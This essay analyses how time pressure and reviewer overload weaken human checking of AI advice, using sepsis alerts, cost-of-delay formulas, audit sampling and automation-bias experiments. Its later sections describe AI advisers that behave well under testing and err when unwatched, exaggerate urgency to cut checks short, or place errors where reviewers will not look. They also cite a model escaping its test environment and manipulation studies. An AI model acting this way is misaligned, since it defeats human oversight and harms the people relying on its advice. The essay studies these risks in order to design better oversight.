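# When decisions move faster than people can check AI advice

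## Acting on AI advice before it can be checked

Hospitals, armed forces, trading firms and software companies now take advice from AI systems. This can be a recommendation, a ranking, a forecast or a draft, and it counts as advice because a person still formally decides what to do with it. That person's review, which many people find reassuring, protects against bad advice only if it is finished before the decision is due. When it is, it matters less how the AI arrived at the advice or what it was aiming at.

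Sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs due to infection, is a well-documented example. It kills about 13 million people a year, according to the international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Suppose the software raises an alert for a patient whose blood pressure has collapsed. Septic shock is one of several possible causes. The guideline recommends giving antibiotics within an hour of recognizing septic shock, and according to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* this applies even when the diagnosis is only "possible". Laboratory tests can take up to three days to confirm an infection and show which drugs work against it, as *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients* notes.

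When the hour is up, the doctor can't tell from the alert itself whether it is right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that only 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. Counted by prediction rather than by patient, there were roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, also reports a low share of correct alerts. These figures describe all flagged patients, and a patient already in shock is presumably more likely than most of them to have sepsis. Examining the patient also helps the doctor judge how likely sepsis is, but it doesn't confirm sepsis or rule it out.

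Doctors in this position give the antibiotics, and they seem right to. A needless course can damage the kidneys, cause a gut infection or feed drug resistance, but untreated septic shock kills. In *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a cohort study of 29,647 adults, timely antibiotics were associated with lower mortality at 30 days. The evidence is observational because randomising patients to delay is hard to do. Imperfect alerts can also help. Prescott and colleagues cite a trial with 60,055 patients in which an electronic alert system, together with staff education and feedback, cut deaths in hospital within 90 days by about 15% in relative terms. Acting on unchecked advice is sometimes the best available choice. Checking the alert does very little to protect patients during that hour. They are protected because the odds are roughly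 known and a mistaken dose is usually tolerable.

### The checking argument and the objection to it

The checking argument is the claim that people who check an AI's advice are safe even if they cannot trust its aims. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether the advice is right without relying on the AI's word. Reading the AI's explanation and finding it convincing doesn't count.

The argument is strongest for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze in which an AI says that a way through exists and highlights it. Finding a route might take an exhaustive search, but anyone can trace the highlighted one and see whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall. The AI's motives don't affect this check. Even here, the check can only confirm that a way through exists, since a bad route doesn't prove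 that there is none.

In a second example, a person who sorts images correctly 80% of the time gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but the person can always tell when the AI is right. The person accepts those answers and works out the rest themselves, so the pair scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, slightly better than the person alone. If the person can't tell when the AI is right, they do best to ignore it and score 80%, because following it blindly gives 10%.

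It is unclear how much real advice resembles the maze. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons from earlier studies in which people made decisions with an AI's recommendation and its explanation. The explanation let people verify the answer in only five, and only in those five did explanations clearly help the person and AI together outperform either one alone. A study of sepsis treatment was among the other 24. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, so the match supports their theory but is not an independent test of it. They also connect verification to older psychology research on group decisions, which holds that a group adopts a correct answer only if the member who has it also has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

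Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make a related argument about much more capable systems. They propose a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own, trained to explain the world and attach probabilities to its explanations. Human scientists could use it as a research tool and ask it to justify each step of an argument, as a peer reviewer would. Besides this questioning, they want the system to be honest by design, and they propose using it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

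People may be able to check AI advice by working through the argument for it step by step, but this takes time they may not have. Even if they have the time, they may expect a rival to use it to get ahead. Bengio and colleagues themselves name competitive pressure as a reason developers become less cautious. The objection from time and competition is that safety depends on whether people check advice before they act, and the checking argument describes only how they could.

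The decision window is the time from receiving advice until it is too late to act on it. For the patient in shock, it is about an hour. The checking time is how long it takes to check one piece of advice adequately, which can be three days for the same patient. Decision tempo covers both the window for each decision and the number of decisions per hour, so two dozen false alerts for each true one can overwhelm a ward even if no single alert is urgent. Review capacity is the number of decisions per hour that the available people can check adequately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents exceed this capacity and reviewers receive one approval request after another until they approve by reflex.

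Saturation can be hard to see from outside. Many organisations promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens, but people can keep approving actions on schedule long after they have stopped checking them. Rubber-stamping means approving advice without a check that could have led to refusal. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) attributes it to conditions in which people move too fast, lack the underlying data or work for an institution that rewards speed over verification. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, makes rubber-stamping more likely. The two are distinct, though, because a person can rubber-stamp advice while knowing that it might be wrong.

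### Why the check does not happen

The doctor treating the patient in shock doesn't have time to check the advice adequately, so urging more care won't help. People can instead set a policy in advance, such as treating everyone who meets certain criteria, and accept its error rate, or they can make sure a faster check is available next time.

When a patient may have sepsis but is not in shock, the doctor has time to check the advice, though waiting probably harms some patients. The 2026 guideline, as *Sepsis* summarises it, allows a rapid, time-limited investigation, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. Final laboratory results take longer than that, but the investigation may reveal another diagnosis. The benefit of early antibiotics is also less clear without shock. As a rough rule, if the check would catch an error, it is worth waiting for when the chance that the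 advice is wrong, multiplied by the harm of following wrong advice, exceeds the expected harm of the delay. Reasonable doctors will estimate these quantities differently.

People sometimes skip a check even when they have time for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality and let them decide when to move on once the code passed. Participants missed 43 of 71 defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks in which they resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the other tasks.

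Participants must have spent some of those extra five minutes on repairs. Some also missed defects even though they checked, either because their tests were too generic to reveal the fault or because they misread evidence of it. Still, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out, participants resolved 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. Practice may explain part of the gain, but participants could evidently have done many of the checks they had skipped.

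In the same team's interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one participant said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality." Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a similar problem in institutions. When time is scarce and targets reward output, questioning the system seems to officials to be more trouble than it is worth, and human review becomes "procedural theater". He also reports from his own research that people come to rely on tools that give direct answers, and then miss even obvious errors. If that is right, people who habitually skip checks become worse at the checks they do later.

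Afterwards, people in any of these positions may say that there was no time to check the advice. That is true only if an adequate check would have taken longer than the time left, and somebody can usually estimate both.

### Where the deadline comes from

Some deadlines come from an outside event or an adversary, such as worsening shock or an incoming missile. The person deciding cannot postpone them but may be able to gain time by starting sooner. For example, CHEST Physician reports that the new sepsis guideline conditionally recommends screening patients on the way to hospital, so that staff recognise the illness earlier.

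Other deadlines come from a rival who may act first. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that without AI tools "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". Governments reason in the same way. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The memo tells readers to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It asks for the latest AI models to be in service within 30 days of public release, but gives no estimate of how long adequate testing would take. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that barriers in areas including test and evaluation now count as "operational risks". Small Wars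 Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds the same priority in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which it interprets as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

These documents concern how fast the armed forces adopt AI, not how many seconds an officer should spend on a recommendation. But whether a new model is fit for use is also a decision, and it must be made within 30 days. A side that extends this deadline alone runs some risk of falling behind its rival, though the two could extend it together. Either side may also be overestimating how fast the other is moving, in which case both are rushing unnecessarily.

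Some deadlines are set by the decision-maker, their organisation or its regulator, such as a release date, a productivity target or a reporting rule. For example, the US Medicare and Medicaid programmes' SEP-1 rule sets strict times for giving antibiotics in severe sepsis. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* reports that professional societies have objected to rigid times where the diagnosis is uncertain. To clinicians, a regulator's deadline may feel as fixed as one set by the patient's illness, but officials can change it.

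Many deadlines depend partly on events and partly on people's choices. The sepsis guideline's one-hour limit is based on how quickly patients deteriorate, but a committee chose the number and decided which patients it covers. Since 2021 the guideline has varied the timing by how ill the patient is and how likely sepsis is. Kathryn Pendleton, a physician quoted in CHEST Physician, says the 2026 edition has "backed off a bit" from the one-hour instruction, whereas *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* calls the timing largely unchanged. Either way, people can dispute the limit, unlike the course of the illness. Before accepting that AI advice can't be checked in time, it is worth finding out who set the deadline, because if the people working to it set it themselves, the simplest remedy may be to move it.

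### Mistakes and aims

The bad advice described so far has come from error. The sepsis model's predictions are often wrong, but it has no aims of its own. A more worrying possibility is a system that does have its own aims and gives advice that serves them. An aligned AI is one whose aims match what its users and developers intend, though it can still give badly mistaken advice.

It is still unclear how likely the worrying case is. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs tend to become more driven and to behave more like agents. Its examples include an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That model took unexpected initiative on an assigned task, which is quite different from giving slanted advice. Bengio and colleagues describe a more closely related mechanism called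 goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing, but then behaves differently in use. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that none of this requires malice, and that unsafe competitive deployment can do serious harm even if no system is misaligned.

The difference matters most when there is no time to check. Following advice unchecked can be sensible. Fok and Weld imagine a person who has been right 60% of the time and an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time; if the person is unsure, they should defer. The doctor's reasoning about the alert is similar, because its past errors are a fair guide to the next one. This works only if errors are equally likely whether or not anyone is checking. A system with aims of its own might have a spotless record because its earlier advice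 was easy to check, or because nothing it wanted was at stake. That record would be a poor guide to an urgent decision where the system had something to gain. Such a system could also leave less time to check by giving its advice late or overstating the urgency. Even if every statement it made passed a check, it could still leave out the option the person would have preferred. These are inferences about what such a system could do, not observations.

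When an adviser is honest but fallible, acting without a check means more errors, at a rate that people can measure and plan for. When the adviser may have other aims, the check was the only protection, because the argument for checking assumes that nobody can vouch for those aims. The non-agentic system that Bengio and colleagues propose would, if it worked, remove the worry about aims but not the worry about errors. A doctor using it might get better estimates of the odds, honestly stated, but would still have to act within an hour, while the laboratory results could take up to three days.

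## How much checking fits into the time available

The rough rule for when to wait for a check can be made more precise by allowing for checks that miss errors and by pricing each minute of delay. For a single decision, check when

(chance of error) × (chance the check catches it) × (loss) > (cost of delay per minute) × (checking time in minutes).

A check is worth making when the average loss it prevents is greater than the cost of waiting for it. Suppose a company's online service is down and an AI system recommends a repair. There is a 2% chance that the repair is wrong and would destroy records worth $1 million. An engineer would need 60 minutes to check it and would notice a fault 95% of the time. The check therefore prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $19,000. If the outage costs $200 a minute, the hour costs $12,000 and she should check. If it costs $500 a minute,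 the hour costs $30,000 and the full check isn't worth it. The break-even point is about $317 a minute.

The engineer could also check for less than an hour, since a short check may be useful even when there is no time for an adequate one. Suppose, again as an invented example, that t minutes of checking find an existing fault with probability 1 − e^(−t/20). The first 20 minutes then find 63% of faults, the next 20 find 63% of those that remain, and an hour finds 95%. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a curve of this shape in a model of workers who hand tasks to AI, because each extra bit of effort tends to find less than the one before. The engineer should stop when another minute of checking would prevent less loss than the minute costs. If delay costs $500 a minute, she should stop after about 14 minutes, when she has a 50% chance of having found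 any existing fault. That check is worth about $3,100 after subtracting the cost of the delay. At $200 a minute she should stop after 32 minutes, and above $1,000 a minute she should not check at all.

In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who catches an AI's error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may also fail. If the engineer's own repair would go just as badly wrong one time in four, the hour's check is worth $14,250 rather than $19,000, before counting the time she spends on the new repair. The worker also has less at stake than the employer. In their illustrative example, the gap between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. A rational worker may therefore skip a check that the employer would want. Small differences in checking ability also matter in the model. One worker may do a task by hand while another, who is slightly better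 at checking, delegates it and checks the result.

If the check isn't worthwhile, the engineer still has to decide whether to install the repair. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who face a large number of easily written papers and can ignore, verify or trust each one. When checks catch only some errors, the choice between verifying and trusting follows the one-line rule above. The choice between trusting and ignoring is a separate comparison. Suppose the engineer could restore a backup instead, and a correct repair would save $15,000 compared with the backup. Installing the repair unchecked would, on average, save $14,700 and lose $20,000, so she should use the backup. If a correct repair would save $30,000, she should install it. Kuhle's model also implies that checks are worth most for sources of middling reliability, since people can reasonably trust very reliable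 sources and ignore very unreliable ones.

A flat price per minute is a simplification too. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013), which examines decisions about transporting trauma patients, defines the expected cost of delay as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. It distinguishes losses that grow steadily with delay from a hard deadline, where waiting does almost no harm until a certain moment and then a great deal, and from a deadline whose timing nobody knows. With a hard deadline, a check that finishes in time takes little more than the reviewer's effort, but one that overruns by a minute may lose everything. An uncertain deadline can be converted into an average loss per minute. If an offer worth $30,000 is equally likely to lapse at any moment in the next hour, each minute of waiting costs $500 on average. Horvitz and Seiver also point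 out that people often don't know how long a failure has been under way, which matters when losses accelerate. Ten minutes of checking may do little harm early in a haemorrhage but be disastrous later.

Delay can also raise the standard of evidence needed to act. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes an action that loses value with time if the diagnosis behind it is right. Suppose the right treatment gains four units of health and the wrong one loses one. Treating is worthwhile if the diagnosis has at least a 20% chance of being right. If waiting halves the gain to two units, the chance has to be at least 33%. So if a doctor spends time on a check and it comes back inconclusive, advice that was worth following at the start may no longer be worth following.

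### More advice than reviewers can check

The rule for one decision assumes that the reviewer has nothing else to do. Usually other advice is waiting, and time spent on one item leaves less for the rest. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) compare two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval per unit of time, and H is the number that a person can meaningfully verify in the same time. When G is no greater than H, reviewers can examine the work itself. As G rises above H, each decision gets less time. When G is far above H, reviewers rely on substitutes, such as passing results from automated software tests, and review becomes a ritual. Romanchuk and Bondar put the change at some multiple of H, which they write as τ, and claim that beyond it checking collapses as a basis for decisions instead of getting gradually worse.

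Romanchuk and Bondar's model is conceptual. They treat "meaningful" verification as a norm without saying how to measure it, and they describe their software examples as schematic. Instead of estimating τ, they argue that for any fixed H, some value of G must be too high. That seems right, but a manager can't use it to tell whether her office has passed the threshold, and there isn't much other evidence to help her. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Large volumes do occur in practice, though. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50.

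Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI recommendations a day and keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which would take about 42 full-time staff. These numbers are invented. The reviewers have 14,400 minutes a day between them, or 14.4 minutes per recommendation. If an adequate check takes an hour, H is 240 a day and G is 1,000. On the curve used for the engineer, the catch rate falls from 95% at 60 minutes to 51% at 14.4 minutes. If 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, about 10 get through, compared with 1 if each check took an hour.

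The office does not have to accept that. Giving every item a full hour would take 42 reviewers on duty instead of ten. At $100 an hour each, the extra 32 would cost about $77,000 a day and stop about nine more errors. Hiring them is worthwhile if a typical error costs more than about $9,000 and the office can find qualified people. If an error costs $1 million, as in the engineer's case, leaving reviewers only 14 minutes per item costs the office far more than the extra staff would.

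Hiring more reviewers helps less if the volume of work keeps growing. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the constraint as volume times review time per item. The paper shows that a load growing at a compound rate eventually overtakes capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year. At 30% annual growth, doubling a fixed capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load helps more. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields such as patents, litigation and peer review, where anyone can submit and AI makes submissions easy to produce. A hospital whose staff check AI diagnoses for a known number of patients may be able to keep up.

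There is some evidence that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research finding that when promotions reduce the hours patent examiners get for each application, the examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Overload can also make an adviser look better than it is. If reviewers catch 10 of the 20 errors in 1,000 items, they record an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 2%. If the volume doubles to 2,000 with the same staff, each item gets 7.2 minutes and the catch rate drops to 30%, so reviewers catch 12 of the 40 errors and miss 28. The recorded rate falls to 0.6%, and a manager might conclude from it that the system is improving and cut the number of reviewers.

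These figures get worse steadily, without the sudden collapse that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, because the assumed curve makes even the first minute of checking useful. In many checks, the first few minutes catch nothing. A reviewer may need ten minutes just to understand the case before she can notice anything wrong with it. If the same curve starts only after those ten minutes, the catch rate at 14.4 minutes is 20%, not 51%. At 1,440 recommendations a day, each item gets ten minutes and reviewers catch nothing. Whether the catch rate collapses suddenly therefore depends mostly on how long reviewers need to understand a case, which an office could measure.

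Faster checks would help. In Kuhle's model, the number of verified papers stays fixed as the total grows, so the verified share shrinks towards zero. The share rises instead if AI cuts the effort of checking proportionally faster than the effort of writing. In the worked example, a tool that cut an adequate check from 60 minutes to 14.4 would let the ten reviewers check everything properly. Software is a promising case because programs can test it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts it with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the result.

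It is less clear how much of the checking a second AI can take over. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. A second model that shares the first one's mistakes isn't an independent check, because it will approve many of them. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. It is plausible that reviewers then understand the decision less, but the claim that this causes more harm needs more support, because the tests may catch more errors than reviewers stop catching.

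### Spreading the time or choosing what to check

The ten reviewers could fully check 240 recommendations and let the other 760 through unread, instead of giving every item 14.4 minutes. If they pick the 240 at random, they see about 4.8 of the 20 errors and catch 4.6. Giving every item 14.4 minutes catches about 10. Random full checks do worse because reviewers find much less in the last 45 minutes of a full check than they would in the first 15 minutes on another item.

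Fully checking a selection of items catches more errors than spreading the time across all of them when reviewers have a good idea of where the errors are. A full check catches 95% of errors, so the 240 chosen items, about a quarter of the total, must contain at least 11 of the 20 errors for selection to do better. Past mistakes, unusual inputs or a low confidence score from the system might help reviewers choose those items.

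Mixing the two approaches often works better still. The theory for choosing the mixture comes from the US Navy's search for submarines in the Second World War. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, sets out the standard plan, which puts effort first where the target is most likely to be. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains this as a rate of return: the searcher adds effort wherever the next unit is worth most, and moves on once the return there drops to the level available elsewhere. Reviewers would therefore check the suspicious items first, then share the remaining time across all the items. The table shows how many of the 20 errors each approach catches.

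| Errors among the 240 most suspicious items | 14.4 minutes on every item | 60 minutes on those 240 only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 (no better than chance) | 10.3 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 11.6 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 15.2 | 15.3 |

In the middle row, the best mixture gives the suspicious items about 32 minutes each and the others about 9. In the bottom row, it gives the suspicious items 53 minutes each and the others about 2, which is close to checking only the suspicious items.

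The table ignores the time needed to understand a case. If the first ten minutes of every check go to understanding the case and reveal no errors, spreading the time thinly catches only 4 errors, and full checks of randomly chosen items catch slightly more. When checkers have no suspicions about which items are wrong, the best plan is then to pick about 530 items at random and spend 27 minutes on each, which catches about 6 errors.

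How well the plan works depends on how accurately the reviewers judge where the errors are. Hong shows that a search plan that is optimal by the searcher's own probabilities can have a lower true chance of success than a different plan. If the office's warning signs come from last year's system and this year's system makes its errors elsewhere, reviewers will spend most of their time on the wrong 240 items. Spreading the time thinly across all the items catches about 10 errors wherever they are.

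Items also differ in how much harm an error would do and how quickly delay becomes harmful. Horvitz and Seiver describe Vista, a system NASA used at its Mission Control Center, which ranked the information it displayed by the expected harm from delayed action. An office could order its queue the same way, starting with items where an error is likely and would do serious harm, as long as the check can finish in time to affect the decision.

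### When the adviser can choose when to err

So far every example has used an average error rate, which describes the risk only if the adviser isn't choosing when to err.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show that how much a company can learn from the same number of tests depends on how the AI behaves. They imagine a company that tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times, intends to use it 10,000 times and starts out thinking that it is as likely to be misaligned as not. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in a fixed 1% of cases, passing all 1,000 tests lowers the odds that it is misaligned to below 1 in 20,000. If it can recognise tests, it can behave well in all of them and badly afterwards, so the company learns nothing from a perfect score. If it can't tell tests from real use but can choose how often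 to misbehave, its best policy in the simplest version is to misbehave in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten pieces of insecure code in use.

Kovařík and colleagues call these toy models, and they stress that the AI doesn't need to be conscious or have real desires for the argument to hold. It only needs to behave as if it were reasoning strategically. The same logic applies to recommendations that people have time to check and those that they don't. Suppose that 20 of the office's 1,000 daily recommendations are so urgent that nobody reviews them. If all 20 errors fall among those, the average error rate is still 2% and reviewers find no errors in anything they check, but every urgent recommendation is wrong. With $1 million at stake, a full check on one of them is worth $950,000 instead of $19,000, and even at $500 a minute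 the wait costs only $30,000. If the office relied on the average error rate, it would decide that a $19,000 check didn't justify a $30,000 wait, and it would approve all 20 wrong recommendations.

The stakes can vary as well as the timing. Suppose 990 of the recommendations could each lose $10,000 and the other ten could each lose $10 million. An adviser that errs at random in 2% of cases costs the office about $2.2 million a day. One that makes the same number of errors but gets the ten biggest decisions wrong costs about $100 million. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats each remaining error as if it led to the worst available outcome, because the few errors left might be coordinated. On that reasoning, a low error rate is enough only where a few bad actions couldn't do unacceptable harm. A decision to launch a missile doesn't meet that condition, though many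 everyday uses of AI probably do.

An adviser can also raise the apparent cost of delay by making a matter look urgent. In the engineer's case, the outage actually costs $200 a minute, and an hour's check is worth $7,000 more than the delay costs. If the AI convinces her that the outage costs $500 a minute, she will cut the check to 14 minutes or, if she considers only full checks, skip it. This can happen even if the recommendation itself contains nothing false for her to detect.

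Researchers have started to look for this kind of pressure. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in conversations with language models, has a "False Urgency" category for cases in which an AI uses time pressure to leave the user no chance to reflect or cross-check. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, some of whom discussed a topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They checked the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency or scarcity. When they told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did.

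These results show that a current model can put improper pressure on people and sometimes does so without being told to. They provide little evidence about deadlines, since the most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt. The researchers also supplied the hidden goal themselves, and more frequent manipulation wasn't consistently associated with more success in changing people's minds. So it remains unclear how often an AI adviser would exaggerate urgency on its own, or how well that would work on a professional who knows the real consequences of waiting.

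Checking only the most suspicious items has a serious weakness against an adviser like this. If the system can work out which 240 recommendations the reviewers will check, it can keep those correct and put its errors in the other 760, and full checks on the 240 will catch nothing. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warning signs, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Even modest sampling is more likely to catch a fault when it is repeated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three.

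Suppose that the office sets aside 40 of its 240 full checks for items picked at random, including urgent ones, even though this delays them. The random checks then have a 3.8% chance of catching any given wrong recommendation. If an adviser deliberately gives 20 a day, it has a 54% chance of getting caught on the first day and a 79% chance within two days. These figures assume that the checks work equally well on deliberate errors, but an adviser that can choose when to err may also be able to choose errors that are hard to see. They also assume that the adviser errs repeatedly. If it behaves perfectly until it gives a single wrong recommendation on a decisive matter, that recommendation has a 96% chance of getting past the random checks.

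## What people do with AI advice when time is short

The calculations above assume that a reviewer with 14 minutes spends all of them looking for errors. Real reviewers may instead ignore the advice and work the problem out alone, or accept it and go on to the next case. A shorter deadline could push them either way. Researchers have tried to find out which by giving people a task, a time limit, and an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong.

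### Wrong advice without a clock

Many people follow wrong AI advice even when they aren't rushed, so an experiment on time pressure has to measure how much more often they do so under pressure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a demonstration of automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

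Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure different things. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. They also cite a review in which clinicians replaced a correct judgement with the computer's incorrect one at rates between 6% and 11%.

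Most of this research predates AI advisers that write fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that confident wording makes people accept more advice than they should, but found no studies that tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

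Some evidence from real consultations points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, which seems too strong. The notes would also look alike if doctors copied a chatbot that usually wrote what they would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't single out the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

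### Professionals against the clock

The most informative test of time pressure on professionals comes from pathology. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* analyses the data further. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, the same 20 with an AI model's estimate shown. The model was a real one that was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half the images.

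The AI reduced the specialists' average error both with and without the countdown. Without it, the error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The specialists also gave the AI more weight when they were hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it fully, their average rose from 0.49 to 0.55, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

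To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues looked at a threshold that matters for treatment, because one kind of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. They counted the cases in which a specialist had first put an image on the correct side of 25%, and then, after seeing an incorrect AI estimate, put it on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. Nineteen of those were under the countdown and nineteen were not. (In another 29 cases, the AI's correct estimate led a specialist to fix a mistake.)

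Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 cases with time pressure and 19 without. The final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points in the hurried cases and 19.4 in the unhurried ones. The researchers conclude that pressure appears to make automation bias more severe, though they had too few cases for their usual statistical tests. A rough calculation from the spread they report puts the gap in average error at less than one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With so few cases, pressure could also have raised or lowered the rate of overturned judgements by about four percentage points without the experiment showing it.

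The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so a specialist was more likely than that to defer to the AI when it was wrong. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and a person who looks at the same image two weeks later might cross the 25% line without any advice. Nobody did the second round without the AI, so the experiment can't show how many reversals the AI caused.

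Emergency medicine is closer to the situations where people can't finish checking the advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US hospital systems to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians heard each of 12 simulated patients described for about a minute and a half, then had 30 seconds to finish deciding. For some patients they had no AI support. For others, a display summarised the findings as they came in and sometimes then added a recommendation. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

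With the recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times the odds with no AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone brought no clear improvement. But in 134 of the 408 decisions that should have come with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Final answers chosen while the voice was still talking were right 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 56% with no AI. The recommendation wasn't on the screen yet, so it can hardly explain that part of the gain.

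Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and ended with a wrong answer in 34 of them. In 26 of those 34, they had picked that answer before the recommendation appeared, so the wrong advice might have caused the other eight. Mastrianni and colleagues had no group without a time limit, so they can't say what effect the limit had. Their results do show that when time is short, people can decide without using or checking the advice. Experts who decide within seconds may therefore not be misled by wrong advice.

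The military experiment is the hardest to interpret. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators. They had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. An attack was plainly justified in some scenarios and plainly wrong in others. In morally difficult scenarios, participants had to weigh a military gain, and sometimes the safety of allied troops, against likely harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers expected the 4-second limit to make participants rely on the AI and so change their decisions.

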